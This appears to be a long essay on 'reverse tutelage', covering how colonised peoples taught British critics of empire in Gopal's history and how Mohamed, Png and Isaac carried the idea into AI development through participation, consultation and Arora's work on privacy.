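# Reverse tutelage in technology development: how people far from the developers have advised them, and what changed

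## The idea and the terms it uses

In reverse tutelage, people at the periphery teach the centre that holds power. They live with the centre's decisions but have little say in them. The term applies only where the centre changes its views or decisions as a result of this teaching.

The rest of this section uses an invented example. A company in London sells a phone app that tells maize farmers when to sow, and its model uses the first heavy rain of the season as the signal. Growers in a dry valley on another continent write to say that three dry weeks usually follow their first rain and kill the seedlings, so experienced growers wait for the second rain. The company changes the rule for the valley. The growers have no engineers and no seat on the board, but they have taught the company something about maize that its own staff had missed.

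The term "reverse tutelage" comes from the literary scholar Priyamvada Gopal, who used it in 2019 to describe the influence of colonial rebellion on British dissent. Adom Getachew explained this use in the London Review of Books. *Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) then applied the term to AI.

### The tutelage that the phrase reverses

In colonial usage, tutelage meant guiding peoples whom the guide judged unready to govern themselves, and it was a standard justification for ruling them. The doctrine was written into Article 22 of the Covenant of the League of Nations, the League's founding document, which took effect on 10 January 1920, according to the U.S. State Department's *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)*. Article 22, reprinted in the United Nations' *Question of Palestine* collection, dealt with territories that the losers of the First World War no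 longer ruled. It described the inhabitants as "peoples not yet able to stand by themselves" and their well-being as a "sacred trust of civilization". Under the article, the best way to fulfil this trust was to give their "tutelage" to "advanced nations" that had the resources, experience or geographical position for the task and would rule as Mandatories on the League's behalf.

The drafters then divided the peoples under tutelage into three grades. They judged certain communities of the former Ottoman Empire developed enough to be provisionally recognized as independent nations, with a Mandatory to advise them until they could stand alone. They ranked the peoples of Central Africa lower and had a Mandatory administer them. South West Africa and some Pacific islands could be governed under the Mandatory's own laws as part of its territory, for reasons that included their "remoteness from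 the centres of civilization".

The article mentions the wishes of the governed only for the Ottoman communities. Their wishes were to be "a principal consideration" in the choice of Mandatory, so they had a say in who would supervise them, but others made the decision. The article contains no test for when a people could stand alone. It requires the Mandatory to report to the League's Council every year but gives the people under mandate no way to submit a report of their own.

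Reversing the tutelage reverses only part of this arrangement. Under a mandate the teacher also governed the pupil, but when the periphery teaches the centre, it has no authority over the centre, which can listen politely and carry on as before. Mollema (2024), in *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure*, raises a related worry, that talk of reverse tutelage can revive the old story of Western beneficence, with a North "allowing" the South to take part. Mollema keeps the idea anyway, because people at the periphery experience the harmful consequences of AI at first hand. That seems right, but the worry is a good reason to examine what developers did with the advice they invited.

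### Centre, periphery, coloniality, affected group

The centre, or metropole, is the place or organisation with the power to decide. In Gopal's history it is imperial London, and in most of what follows it is a company that builds AI. The periphery is the people who are affected by the centre's decisions but have little say in them, wherever they live. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that today's technology corporations are metropoles, with civil society and consumers at their periphery, and Mollema wants the idea to cover any affected social group, "wherever situated". A benefits claimant may be at the periphery of the firm whose software scores her claim even if she lives a mile from it.

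Mohamed and colleagues warn that careless use of the two words reduces real lives to pairs such as "North and South". In the valley, for example, the growers will disagree among themselves about the rain, and the largest landowner may have more in common with the company than with the labourers.

Coloniality means patterns of power and knowledge that outlast formal colonial rule. After independence, for example, schools may keep teaching in the colonizer's language and mines may keep the same owners. Mohamed and colleagues draw on the Peruvian scholar Aníbal Quijano, who located this power in control over authority, the economy, gender and sexuality, and knowledge. Control over knowledge matters most here because it includes the power to decide whose observations count. A company exercises a little of that power when it files satellite rainfall readings under "data" and the growers' letter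 under "feedback". Some scholars object to calling such practices "colonial", arguing that data extraction lacks the physical violence of empire. Mollema replies by pointing to military and police uses of AI. Whichever side is right, one can apply the test for reverse tutelage by asking whether the growers changed the company's mind.

An affected group consists of people whose lives an AI system changes, whether or not they use it. *Appendix A* of the AI guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also includes people whom a system affects directly or indirectly, and notes that they "do not necessarily interact" with it. The labourers whom the growers hire at sowing time never open the app, but it changes when they are paid.

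Companies seldom listen to people in that position. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) surveyed 130 AI practitioners about a specific system each had worked on. Of these, 32% said the system affected people who did not use it, and 11% had involved such people. For the general public, the figures were 28% and 4%. This was a convenience sample, with 99 of the 130 coming from a website that recruits research participants, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the gap between affecting people and involving them is wide enough to be credible despite the sampling.

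### The decisions, and when outsiders can speak

Participation, in the broad sense used here, is any arrangement in which people outside the development team contribute to its work, from a survey to a vote. What it can achieve depends on which decisions are still open. An AI developer makes them in roughly this order, with a good deal of looping back:

1. Purpose: what problem the system should solve, and whether to build it at all.
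2. Data: what to collect, from whom, and what to leave out.
3. Labelling: which answers count as correct in the examples, and who marks them.
4. Training: what kind of model to use, and what the training process rewards.
5. Behaviour rules: how the model should act, which some developers write down in a constitution or model specification.
6. Testing: which failures to look for, among which people, and how many to tolerate.
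7. Release: who gets the system, where, and on what terms.
8. Repair: what to fix once people complain, and whether to withdraw the system.

Early choices limit later ones. If the London company has collected only daily rainfall totals when a tester points out that soil moisture matters more, the advice comes several stages too late for an easy fix. Sabelo Mhlambi, a fellow at Stanford, argues in Stanford HAI's *The Movement to Decolonize AI* (2022) that these choices start with designers who pick a problem and funders who decide which systems get capital.

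Companies mostly consult outsiders at the testing stage. The most common methods in the survey by Kallina and colleagues were prototype tests (42%) and usability tests (41%). Eight of the ten practitioners they interviewed said that most outside involvement came late, and none described setting a system's objectives together with its users or with other people it affects. Management or the client had usually set the objectives already.

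Research projects that call themselves participatory do only somewhat better. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) examined 80 papers on such projects. Participants helped to shape the user interface in all 80. They helped to shape the system's scope and purpose in 8, and had input into the model itself in 8, for instance its features or the threshold it uses to make a decision. They could not rule out AI as the solution in any of them, since each project had begun as an AI project. Most of the teams that asked people for their preferences or values did so once, and one industry practitioner said, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours".

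A third count gives a different result from these two, largely because of what each study included. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) mapped 131 participatory AI projects and found participation most often in framing the problem (85 projects), then in governance (72) and evaluation (57). Mushkani concentrated on public, civic and humanitarian work, and included a project only if it documented a way for outsiders to influence decisions, which excludes user tests without such influence. The map therefore shows where outsiders have influence once somebody has arranged for it, and Mushkani cautions that it is not a census. All three counts found little participation in the technical middle stages. Only 16 of the 131 projects had participation in training, and 9 in model development.

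*Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (2024) defends that gap, arguing that non-experts are ordinarily better suited to the first and last stages because the middle needs data scientists and engineers. This is persuasive for the choice of model, but much less so for labelling and behaviour rules, which are also in the middle and depend on judgements such as whether a remark is an insult. Outsiders already do much of the labelling as paid work, but they generally apply the developer's instructions.

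### How far advice gets

Sherry Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation to Model Cities, a US federal programme for poor neighbourhoods, and had watched officials describe almost anything as participation. In *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) sorted the practices into eight rungs by how much power citizens had over the result. The bottom two, manipulation and therapy, are ways of educating or "curing" people. She classed the next three, informing, consultation and placation, as tokenism. Citizens hold power only on the top three rungs, which are partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

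She distinguishes between citizens being heard and being able to insist. Consultation on its own, through surveys, neighbourhood meetings and public hearings, offers "no assurance that citizen concerns and ideas will be taken into account". Placation gives citizens seats on a committee, but officials keep the right to decide. Citizens first gain power at partnership, where they and officials negotiate rules that neither side can change alone. Of the first 75 Model Cities, about fifteen shared power to a significant degree, and in all but one of those, angry demands from residents led the city to negotiate.

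Writers have applied the ladder of participation to AI. *The Right to AI* (2025) places users in traditional AI practice no higher than the informing or consultation rung. *The urban right to AI* (2026) places user surveys, one-off consultations and transparency reports on the ladder's tokenistic middle rungs, where they create no enforceable right to influence.

The five degrees of influence below are a device of this report, adapted from Arnstein's ladder.

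| Degree of influence | What becomes of the advice | In the case of the sowing app |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | The centre does not answer | Nobody opens the growers' letter |
| Reply without change | The centre answers and decides as before | The growers get a thank-you note and the same alerts |
| Repair after release | The centre changes a system already in use | The new rule arrives after a lost crop |
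| Change before release | The centre changes the system before people depend on it | Growers try an early version, and the company corrects the rule before selling the app |
| A share in the decision | The advisers hold votes, a veto or a binding contract | The company cannot sell the app in the valley until the growers' association agrees |

Arnstein graded arrangements by who could insist on what. The degrees adapted from her steps grade outcomes, which can differ between arrangements on the same step. She classes cases from Denver and New Haven as consultation, for example, but residents changed a plan in Denver and were given only the appearance of participation in New Haven. The Denver planners assumed that residents who paid high prices at local shops needed consumer education. The residents explained that the shopkeepers also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the two sides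 agreed to set up credit institutions instead, before anyone had carried out the original plan. In New Haven, officials called some 300 residents to a meeting, asked for a show of hands on items such as a health clinic, and told them that this was participation in planning.

Denver's residents could not make the planners listen, though, and the next group might have met worse planners. A share in the decision therefore ranks highest on the scale, even when consultation alone has produced a better result. Repair ranks below change before release because the fault has already harmed somebody, although some faults appear only in use, and repair is then the best anyone can do. Arnstein conceded that a real ladder might need 150 rungs and that neither the powerful nor the powerless form a single bloc. Both concessions also apply to the five degrees.

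### Did the advice cause the change?

The problem of attribution is that when a change follows advice, something else may have caused it. If the sowing rule changes a month after the growers' letter, the cause may be the letter, a new rainfall dataset, a competitor's better app, a threatened lawsuit or a routine update.

Pressure is the hardest rival explanation to exclude, because it often comes with the advice. One practitioner told Kallina and colleagues that he had found serious risks to a vulnerable group and met managers who cared about the harm to the company's reputation. They would "do a bit", he said, when there was bad press. In such a firm, a warning and a newspaper story could arrive together, and only the story would lead managers to act. Advice and pressure can also have separate effects. When Philadelphia applied for Model Cities money, a community spokesman threatened a protest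 unless residents got time to review the application. The threat won them the chance to write a replacement for the section on citizen participation, and Arnstein reports that the city's application included their text word for word.

The best usable evidence comes from measuring outcomes before and after the advice, with a comparison group that did not receive it. Suppose two companies sell sowing apps in the valley and the growers write to only one. Before the letter, 40% of each app's sowing alerts come on a false start. A year later the figure is 10% for the company that got the letter and 30% for the other. The first app improved by 30 percentage points and the second by 10, so the estimated effect of the letter is 30 − 10 = 20 points. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that changed for both companies, such as better satellite data. It assumes that both would have improved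 at the same pace without the letter, which fails if the growers wrote to the company they thought more likely to listen. If the second company heard about the letter and acted on it too, the estimate is too low. The estimate also cannot show whether the letter worked by informing the company or by frightening it.

A developer's documented reason for a change ranks second. It may appear in a release note, a paper or a published reply that identifies the advice and the change it led to. Unlike the comparison, it is evidence of motive. It carries more weight when it dates from the time of the decision and when the change matches an unusual detail of the advice, such as a rule about the second rain. Its weakness is that the developer writes it. Companies have reason to credit the public for changes they had already planned and sometimes, because of legal concerns, to leave out a critic's name.

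Timing alone is the weakest evidence that a letter caused a change. It can rule the letter out if the change came first, but it can hardly show that the letter caused a later change. A company that updates its model every month will always have an update soon after a letter, whatever the letter contained.

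## How colonial resistance taught British critics of empire

Gopal's *Insurgent Empire* (2019) follows British dissent from the Indian uprising of 1857 to the Mau Mau revolt in Kenya in the 1950s. Sinclair (2019), in *Priyamvada Gopal, Insurgent Empire*, quotes a short version of her thesis: "the resistance of the periphery helped radicalise sections of the metropole." Gopal does not suggest that the rebels persuaded Britain as a whole.

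She argues against the belief that freedom was a British idea that spread to the colonies. Byrd (2022), in *Writing the World at the End of Empire*, traces that belief to 1808, when the abolitionist Thomas Clarkson published the first history of the campaign against the slave trade and credited teachers of Christianity. In 1960 the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, explained the end of empire in much the same way, telling the South African parliament that African nationalism continued the processes that had produced the nation states of Europe. The Trinidadian historian Eric Williams remarked that British historians wrote almost as if Britain had taken up slavery for the pleasure of abolishing it.

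Gopal disputes this account, which treats even rebels as pupils. She calls it the "Caliban" model, after the enslaved character in Shakespeare's *The Tempest* who curses his master in the master's own language. If the model were right, the British could take credit for the end of their empire. According to Saggar's review of the book, Gopal finds that people fighting for freedom drew on indigenous social structures as much as on Western philosophy.

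The learning Gopal describes usually began with a revolt, which the authorities put down with great violence. After reports of the violence reached Britain, some readers began to doubt what they had heard about the empire's benevolence. People Gopal calls "interpreters of insurgency" then explained what the rebels wanted in terms a British audience could adopt, and some dissenters changed their views. This change is the hardest stage to establish, since a critic who cites a revolt may have been a critic before it happened.

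### Reading about revolts: India and Jamaica

In the spring of 1857, Indian soldiers (sepoys) in the East India Company's army rebelled, and peasants joined them. The British press dwelt on the rebels' "barbarism", but many Britons soon also read eyewitness accounts of British troops tying accused rebels to the mouths of cannons and blowing them to pieces.

Ernest Jones read the news differently from most. He was a leader of Chartism, the working-class movement for the vote, which was then in decline, and he took the insurgents as a model for reviving working-class politics in England. Getachew recounts in the London Review of Books that Jones hoped the movement would find new energy once "Indian mismanagement" affected English mines and mills, and that he told English workers they shared a cause and an enemy with "their Hindu brethren".

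Jones seems to have held his opinion before the uprising, though, so it is doubtful that he learned it from the rebels. He published a poem imagining an Indian revolt in 1851 and reissued it as *The Revolt of Hindostan* in 1857, when the uprising gave him an example and an audience.

Richard Congreve, a Positivist follower of the French philosopher Auguste Comte, is a similarly doubtful case. He told English working men that they could judge how the English behaved in India by how the same classes treated them at home. Some historians attribute his stand to a cultural relativism he already held. Getachew suggests instead that he was asking his audience to use their imagination and find common cause with Indians in a shared experience of domination. Her reading presents Congreve as a better teacher of English workers, but it does not show that he learned from the sepoys.

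John Bruce Norton, a lawyer who lived in India, took a more specific lesson from the revolt. *The colony writes back* (Pillai, 2020) reports his argument that Indians had rebelled because they clearly understood the unequal system that a foreign race had imposed on them, against every principle of law and justice. He was answering the view, with which most people in Britain consoled themselves, that it was a soldiers' mutiny provoked by interference with religion. According to Outlook India's *Freedom’s Backstory*, Norton saw the sepoys as teachers because they asked the British to examine their own betrayals. He also claimed to have foreseen the revolt, so he had presumably been listening to Indians before it began.

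Eight years later, in October 1865, several hundred black men and women marched into the town square of Morant Bay, Jamaica, and clashed with the militia. When the rising spread, Governor Edward John Eyre declared martial law. Troops burned peasants' houses and flogged and shot hundreds of presumed rebels. Eyre's government also executed George William Gordon, a member of Jamaica's House of Assembly, on a charge of conspiracy. British newspapers printed Gordon's last letter to his wife, in which he defended his advice that the peasants "seek redress in a legitimate way".

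Frederic Harrison, a Positivist lawyer and former pupil of Congreve, joined the Jamaica Committee, which had formed to oppose Eyre's use of martial law. In letters to the *Daily News* he argued that a government could not make separate rules for black subjects without endangering white ones. What officials did in a colony today, he wrote, "may be done in Ireland tomorrow and England hereafter". Edward Beesly, a fellow member of the committee, thought this had already happened. In 1866 the authorities had moved against people demonstrating for manhood suffrage in London's Hyde Park, and Beesly wrote that there, as in Jamaica, the wealthy were using the state "to put down the lower orders".

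Byrd accepts Gopal's argument that Harrison went beyond pity for victims, and that Jamaican protest pushed some British liberals towards a more racially inclusive idea of rights. But the Jamaicans had mainly been talking about land, which played no part in Harrison's argument. Estate owners complained of tenants who refused to pay rent, saying the Queen had given them the place along with their freedom. Other Jamaicans held mass meetings to urge a petition to the Queen for land, on which they were willing to pay taxes. Harrison instead took from Jamaica a warning about martial law and the safety of every citizen.

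The reviewer Zaib un Nisa Aziz, quoted in Wikipedia's article *Insurgent Empire*, makes a more general version of this complaint. Aziz argues that Gopal blurs two traditions, one that criticised how Britain governed its empire and one that denied its right to have an empire. Harrison's letters on martial law belong to the first. They still count as evidence of learning, but of a smaller lesson than the phrase "anticolonial resistance" suggests.

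### Going to see: Egypt and Bengal

Wilfrid Blunt, an aristocrat and poet, had studied Egyptian politics and come to distrust British tales of "Oriental corruption", but he still hoped to win Arab society over to British liberal values. In 1881 he went to Egypt, tasked with persuading Colonel Ahmad Urabi, a popular nationalist leader, that European rule was legitimate. He returned to London in the spring of 1882 convinced of Urabi's cause, and Gopal writes that he came to see himself as an Egyptian nationalist.

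Blunt's case is far better evidence of learning than Jones's, because Blunt had a known position beforehand and had gone out to teach. The view he brought home also contradicted British newspapers and official sources, which, as Sinclair notes from Gopal's account, described Urabi before the invasion of 1882 as a "military oppressor" and a "dictator".

Blunt campaigned against Britain's occupation of Egypt but failed to prevent it. After Urabi was arrested for rebellion, Blunt demanded a fair trial for him. Saggar finds that Blunt sometimes romanticised resistance, and even Gopal thinks his sense of his own role "veers into bombast".

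In 1905, the British partition of Bengal set off the Swadeshi movement, whose supporters boycotted British goods and promoted Indian industry. The Labour MPs Keir Hardie and Ramsay MacDonald and the journalist Henry Nevinson later went to India and met the movement's leaders. MacDonald, who travelled in Bengal in 1909, admired a nationalism that was "creating India by song and worship" and warned that the government could not rely on the masses to stay placid. He still wanted to preserve India's bond with Britain, but on more respectable terms. Aurobindo Ghose, one of the leaders he met, thought that such Englishmen sincerely wished to help but could be "little better than sympathetic spectators".

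### Working together in London

Between the world wars, more of the colonial subjects who taught British critics of empire lived in Britain. In London they could speak, organise and stand for election more freely than the authorities allowed at home. In 1922 the voters of Battersea North elected Shapurji Saklatvala, a Communist from Bombay, as the third Indian to sit in the House of Commons. He said he spoke both for his British electors and as a member of "the conquered and enslaved subject races".

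Saklatvala made an economic argument to British workers. If the labour movement accepted lower standards for workers in the colonies, he said, employers would use those standards to drag down wages and conditions in Britain, a result he called "a rapid Indianising" of the British working class. He also asked why people praised the democratic spirit of white crowds who demanded their rights but called Indians seditious for doing the same. His presence in the House did little to change how the government took advice on India. While he was an MP, it set up the Simon Commission to study constitutional reform there and appointed no Indian members.

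The Jamaican poet Claude McKay wrote to the black nationalist leader Marcus Garvey that they had "a great wall to batter down" and should welcome anyone at work on the other side of it. The editors Sylvia Pankhurst and Nancy Cunard were among those people. Pankhurst, a suffragist, published McKay in her paper, the *Workers' Dreadnought*, and Cunard included the Trinidadian Marxist George Padmore in her anthology *Negro*. After Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, both women joined Padmore and his fellow Trinidadian C.L.R. James in a campaigning group, the International African Friends of Abyssinia.

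Padmore, James and their circle also had a new argument, which they summed up as "colonial fascism". They held that the British Empire was continuous with the regimes of Hitler and Mussolini, and Padmore called the colonies a breeding ground for the fascist mentality then loose in Europe. They therefore thought it futile to fight fascism only in Europe. *Empire of Dissent*, by Bromfield, Clements and colleagues, recounts that during the war Padmore applied the same reasoning to the Allies, who promised to restore self-government in Europe while Britain refused it to its colonies.

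Shohat (2020), in *Gopal, Priyamvada*, describes how Gopal uses the phrase to follow the idea from one group to another. A London organisation of African and Caribbean activists published the idea in its journal in the 1930s, and it appeared shortly afterwards in the *New Leader*, the weekly of the Independent Labour Party (ILP), a socialist party to the left of Labour. Some of those appearances prove only that the paper published the activists themselves. For example, Jomo Kenyatta, later Kenya's first head of state, wrote "Down with fascist rule in the colonies" there in 1937.

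An article by Arthur Ballard is better evidence that British members had accepted the point. Ballard wrote that British workers had supported anti-fascists in Spain, Germany and Austria, and asked why they should not also raise a fund for colonial workers fighting British imperialism. He was proposing a supporting role for the British left. In 1945 the ILP's National Council pledged itself to "social justice in Britain and national liberation in the Empire". This case comes closest among Gopal's to a documented change of position by an organisation, though the ILP was a small party with no prospect of governing.

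Fenner Brockway, who led the ILP in the 1930s, is also the pupil in Gopal's last case. He went to Kenya in the early 1950s, during the Mau Mau uprising, which was fought mainly by Kikuyu people. By his own account, he arrived "convinced of the need for both moderation and gradualism". He saw the violence of colonial rule and returned sympathetic to using force in the cause of freedom. According to Wikipedia's summary of the chapter, the Kenyan labour organiser Tom Mboya also moved Brockway to promote decolonisation in public.

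Shohat reports that Gopal also cites Brockway's turn from liberal to radical critic in the 1930s as evidence, so in Gopal's account he learned twice. Both claims can be true if events in Kenya changed his views on the pace of change and the use of violence. They can hardly have introduced him to the case against empire, which his party's paper had been printing for years.

In 1954 he became founding president of the Movement for Colonial Freedom, which brought nationalist leaders together with MPs and union officials and campaigned for Kenyatta's release from prison. Hale's *Insurgency and Dissent on the Home Front* quotes a statement in which the movement declared that only the British and colonial peoples "struggling jointly" could end imperialism.

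Over the century, the main channel moved from newspapers to travel and then to direct collaboration, and the colonised gained more control over the message at each step. In 1857 British readers learned of the sepoys' grievances from British reporters and officials. Blunt could question Urabi in person, but Blunt still relayed the answers to London. By 1937 Kenyatta could write the article himself. These channels overlapped. Gordon's own words reached British readers in 1865, and Brockway was still learning by travel in the 1950s.

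### Forerunners, and a quarrel with postcolonial studies

James appears in Gopal's book and is also a forerunner of it. His *The Black Jacobins* (1938) is a history of the revolution in which the enslaved people of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, freed themselves from France. James describes the revolutions in the colony and in Paris as driving each other on. After the rebels had forced emancipation in the colony, three deputies from Saint-Domingue, one of them formerly enslaved, arrived to take their seats in the Convention in Paris, which then abolished slavery in 1794. In *World makers of the Black Atlantic*, Ghadiali groups James's book with Williams's *Capitalism and Slavery* and W.E.B. Du Bois's *Black Reconstruction* as possible forerunners of the movements that won independence after the Second World War.

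In *Culture and Imperialism* (1993), the literary critic Edward Said called the work of writers from the colonised world who entered Western debate to change it the "voyage in". James was one of his main examples. Said deals chiefly with writers and scholars, while Gopal pays more attention to the revolts they interpreted and the British listeners they were trying to persuade.

Leela Gandhi, a scholar of postcolonial thought, had looked more closely at such listeners in *Affective Communities* (2006), writing about late Victorian vegetarians, socialists, spiritualists and defenders of homosexuality who befriended Indians. In her account, these radicals were already at odds with their own society, which disposed them to make such friends, whereas in Gopal's a crisis in the colonies starts the change. Jones and Congreve fit Gandhi's account somewhat better than Gopal's, while Blunt in Egypt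 fits Gopal's.

The historian Harald Fischer-Tiné, whose review is also included in Wikipedia's survey, thought none of the book's key points were "earthshakingly original" at first sight. He thought the book stood out for its ambition to join them into a single counter-narrative covering a hundred years.

Gopal disagrees with her own field, postcolonial studies, partly over politics. In *A Demanding Relationship with History*, an interview with Shringarpure (2021), she says that much of the field's work from the 1990s onward was "acquiescent in tenor", and that many of its influential voices failed to connect literature with the world outside the text the way Said had. Shohat describes a second disagreement, over postcolonial scholars' long-standing emphasis on what the colonised did for themselves, which neglected their alliances and conflicts with the colonisers. This emphasis unintentionally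 kept the two groups separate in scholarship, as the empire had wanted them to be in life.

Gopal's argument depends on the disputed idea of universal values. If the colonised and the British had no values in common, the sepoys and the Jamaicans could have frightened people in Britain but could not have taught them anything. European colonisers used talk of universal freedom to disguise their power, and one can reject it on those grounds. Gopal agrees that the colonisers' universalism was false, but she told The Nation that other forms exist, and that universalism "most obviously manifests in resistance". She would say that Jamaican peasants who demanded freedom on their own terms were adding to what the word meant for everybody.

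### The reviewers' objections

Shohat's main objection is that Gopal treats activism as text, closely reading speeches, pamphlets, letters and newspapers, and so leaves out most everyday and practical forms of opposition. Nuno Domingos and Ricardo Roque, in Wikipedia's survey, add that attention to large revolts and to intermediaries in Britain should not obscure quieter resistance in the colonies, much of which nobody recorded.

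This matters less for claims about what Blunt or Brockway thought, because texts are good evidence of that, especially where statements survive from both before and after the lesson. They are much weaker evidence of whether ordinary union members agreed, and a method that relies on surviving documents is limited by gaps in the archive. Saggar regrets that the Kenya chapter does not discuss the National Archives' "misplacement" of files on Mau Mau. Gopal herself expresses "great regret" at how few black and Asian women appear.

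Shohat also finds Gopal's story too linear in its path from 1857 to the 1950s. Getachew sees a related risk that Gopal reads the later consensus on national independence back into revolts whose participants wanted something else. Colonial subjects spent decades seeking equal treatment inside the empire. The Indian liberal Dadabhai Naoroji condemned "un-British rule" because he hoped for truly British rule, and Garvey was still insisting on his right of British citizenship in 1918.

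*Insurgent Empire* (Padma-Uday, 2020) reproduces part of a review in which the historian Dinyar Patel criticises Gopal for treating the years before the First World War as a prelude, when productive alliances already existed. In 1885 Lalmohan Ghosh, the first Indian to stand for Parliament, appealed to newly enfranchised labourers and Irishmen in London, much as Saklatvala did forty years later. By 1900 black activists were attending meetings of the London Indian Society, and Indians were helping to plan the first Pan-African Conference.

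These criticisms are right about how events unfolded, but they barely weaken the thesis. Patel's evidence strengthens it, because it shows people from the colonies teaching in London a generation earlier than Gopal emphasises. Naoroji and Garvey do complicate the question of who taught whom. Both men used British promises to criticise British practice, so some of what Britain learned from the colonies was its own doctrine, which the colonised had taken more seriously than the British who wrote it.

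Byrd's objection seems the most serious. He finds only "tantalizing glimpses" of the politics of the colonised in the first half of the book, and asks how the aims of the 1857 rebels compared with those of Swadeshi activists or Jamaican smallholders. He grants that answering this was not Gopal's goal. But judging how well British critics learned from colonised people requires knowing what those people said. The gap between the Jamaicans' demand for land and Harrison's letters on martial law is visible only because some of the Jamaicans' words survive, and a book centred on British listeners will tend to miss other such gaps.

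Bromfield and colleagues, a reading group at the University of Sydney, note that Gopal's book largely leaves out settler colonialism. One of them observes that a non-Indigenous worker in Australia is both a possible comrade and a beneficiary of stolen land, so Saklatvala's kind of appeal to shared class interest is harder to make there. Christian Høgsbjerg, in *Silencing the ‘bristling Blimps’* (2020), would like scholars to try Gopal's method on earlier centuries and other European empires. Such comparisons could test the causal claim, for instance by showing whether dissent also grew in countries whose colonies saw little resistance.

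### Who learned, and how

Miles Taylor, reviewing the book for the *Guardian*, doubted that these radicals had much influence even on the British left. Pillai also observes that most of them remained marginal. Gopal concedes much of this, calling theirs a "minority tradition", and Getachew adds that it rarely swayed public opinion or imperial policy.

British criticism of empire reached its high point with the Movement for Colonial Freedom, which at its height claimed about twenty trade unions and nearly a hundred of the more than six hundred MPs. In 1962 Brockway brought Parliament a petition on behalf of 158,642 Kenyans who demanded the right to farm unused land reserved for Europeans. Kenya became independent the following year, but the petition can explain little of that, because Macmillan had publicly accepted the rise of African nationalism in 1960, and 17 countries had gained independence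 that year.

One of the travellers, MacDonald, later became prime minister. He had admired Bengal's nationalists in 1909, but his sympathy had not led to a different policy by 1933, when he was in office and a court in British India convicted the Meerut defendants, labour activists on trial for conspiracy after a railway strike. Most of the other critics Gopal describes lived in London but had no share in governing the empire, so after their own opinions changed they still had to persuade those in charge.

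The British had not asked to learn from the colonies. James wrote that Britain's colonial class could not imagine that events there might "instruct or inspire" people in advanced countries. The British therefore learned through revolts, in which the rebels suffered terribly. Many of the rebels were not trying to teach Britain anything, and Ghose did not design his politics to appeal to the British public at all. AI companies, unlike the British in Gopal's history, usually choose when to consult people and what to ask them.

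Of her cases, the closest to an invitation is the royal commission the government sent to Jamaica to investigate the causes of the Morant Bay rebellion. Peasants wrote to the commission, calling themselves "disobedient subjects" and saying they would rather fight to the death than go on living as they did. By then troops had shot their neighbours and burned their houses.

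## How the idea was carried into AI

Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac brought reverse tutelage into AI in 2020. Mohamed and Isaac worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, and Png was at the University of Oxford, but they wrote in a personal capacity. They describe technology corporations as metropoles. By that description, Mohamed and Isaac worked inside a metropole and were asking their own colleagues to learn from others.

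### Colonial patterns in AI

Their argument begins with the values that developers build into systems, often without noticing. In the United States, a widely used prediction tool selected patients for extra medical support based on what each had cost the health system. It rejected African-American patients at a higher rate than white patients and denied care to people who needed it. This could happen without anyone intending it. Health systems wanted value for money, and the authors think they pursued it at the expense of other aims, such as correcting racial inequality.

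Mohamed and colleagues group such cases into three patterns. Algorithmic oppression means automated systems that keep one social group beneath another, such as airport scanners that systematically flag transgender travellers for security checks. Algorithmic exploitation means profiting unfairly from people in a weak position. For instance, the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica developed election tools in Nigeria and Kenya partly because data protection law was weaker there than in Britain, where it was based. Algorithmic dispossession means rules that concentrate power or assets in a few hands. At the 2019 G20 summit, India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign a declaration on data flows that they thought ignored their priorities.

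The paper argues that any discussion of power in AI is incomplete without the history of empire. The Cambridge Analytica case could be explained without that history, since firms go where the rules are loose, but the history connects the firm to a long British habit of trying out medical and scientific methods in the colonies. It also raises the question of why the firm's conduct drew international attention only after it affected Western democracies.

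They propose three "tactics", which they do not claim form a complete method. Critical technical practice, an idea from the AI researcher Philip Agre, asks engineers to question their own hidden assumptions while they build. For "renewed affective and political communities", they want developers to replace benevolence with solidarity and to support grassroots groups such as Black in AI. Reverse tutelage brings in outside knowledge that engineers may not discover by questioning their own assumptions, such as the fact that the first rain in a distant valley is a false start to the rainy season.

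Mohamed and colleagues lean towards the view that knowledge is always incomplete and that people with different values will select and interpret it differently. The tactic rests on this view, because a company that could form a complete picture of the world by collecting enough data would not need teachers. On this view, AI researchers also exercise power when they decide what to include in a dataset and what to leave out, and Mohamed and colleagues want reverse tutelage to confront them with that power.

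### Dialogue, documentation and design

The paper describes three modes of reverse tutelage. One is dialogue, in which people from different cultures discuss what technology should do for them. Developers learn about moral ideas and experiences they lack, and should end up with several sets of rules that fit particular places instead of one supposedly universal set. The paper's example is the work on privacy by Payal Arora, a media scholar in Rotterdam.

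Arora (2018), in *Decolonizing Privacy Studies*, calls for "epistemic disobedience", a refusal to accept the field's usual assumptions about whose experience counts as evidence. She argues that researchers have based their theories of privacy mainly on white, middle-class people in the West, which leads them to misread everyone else. In one report on internet trends, 60% of Saudis said they shared "everything" or "most things" online, compared with 15% of Americans and 10% of the French. Commentators concluded that Saudis care less about privacy. Arora rejects this inference. The figures cannot support it because they do not show what a Saudi user leaves out of "everything".

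Arora prefers to predict harm from history. She describes Samira, who lives in a slum in Gujarat and hesitates to declare that she is Muslim to India's biometric identity scheme, because Hindu extremists have used state databases to target Muslims. Johan, from a township in Cape Town, is nervous about South Africa's Smart ID because the apartheid government used a population register to segregate people by race. While privacy researchers tend to worry about the unknown consequences of new kinds of data analysis, Samira and Johan fear something that has already happened. A designer who asked them about it could learn which questions to leave off the form.

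She also points out that poor people go online mainly for leisure, including romance, games and pornography, according to studies of what they do there. Development projects tend to make the more flattering assumption that poor farmers check crop prices and women look up health advice for their children. A designer who protects only a farmer's crop data therefore misses most of what the farmer might want to hide.

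The essay is an odd choice as an example of dialogue, though, because Arora is addressing other scholars and reports no conversation between people like Samira or Johan and anyone who designed their identity schemes. Her role is closer to that of the "interpreters of insurgency" in Gopal's history. Developers could learn a good deal from the essay, but it contains no evidence that any of them learned from it.

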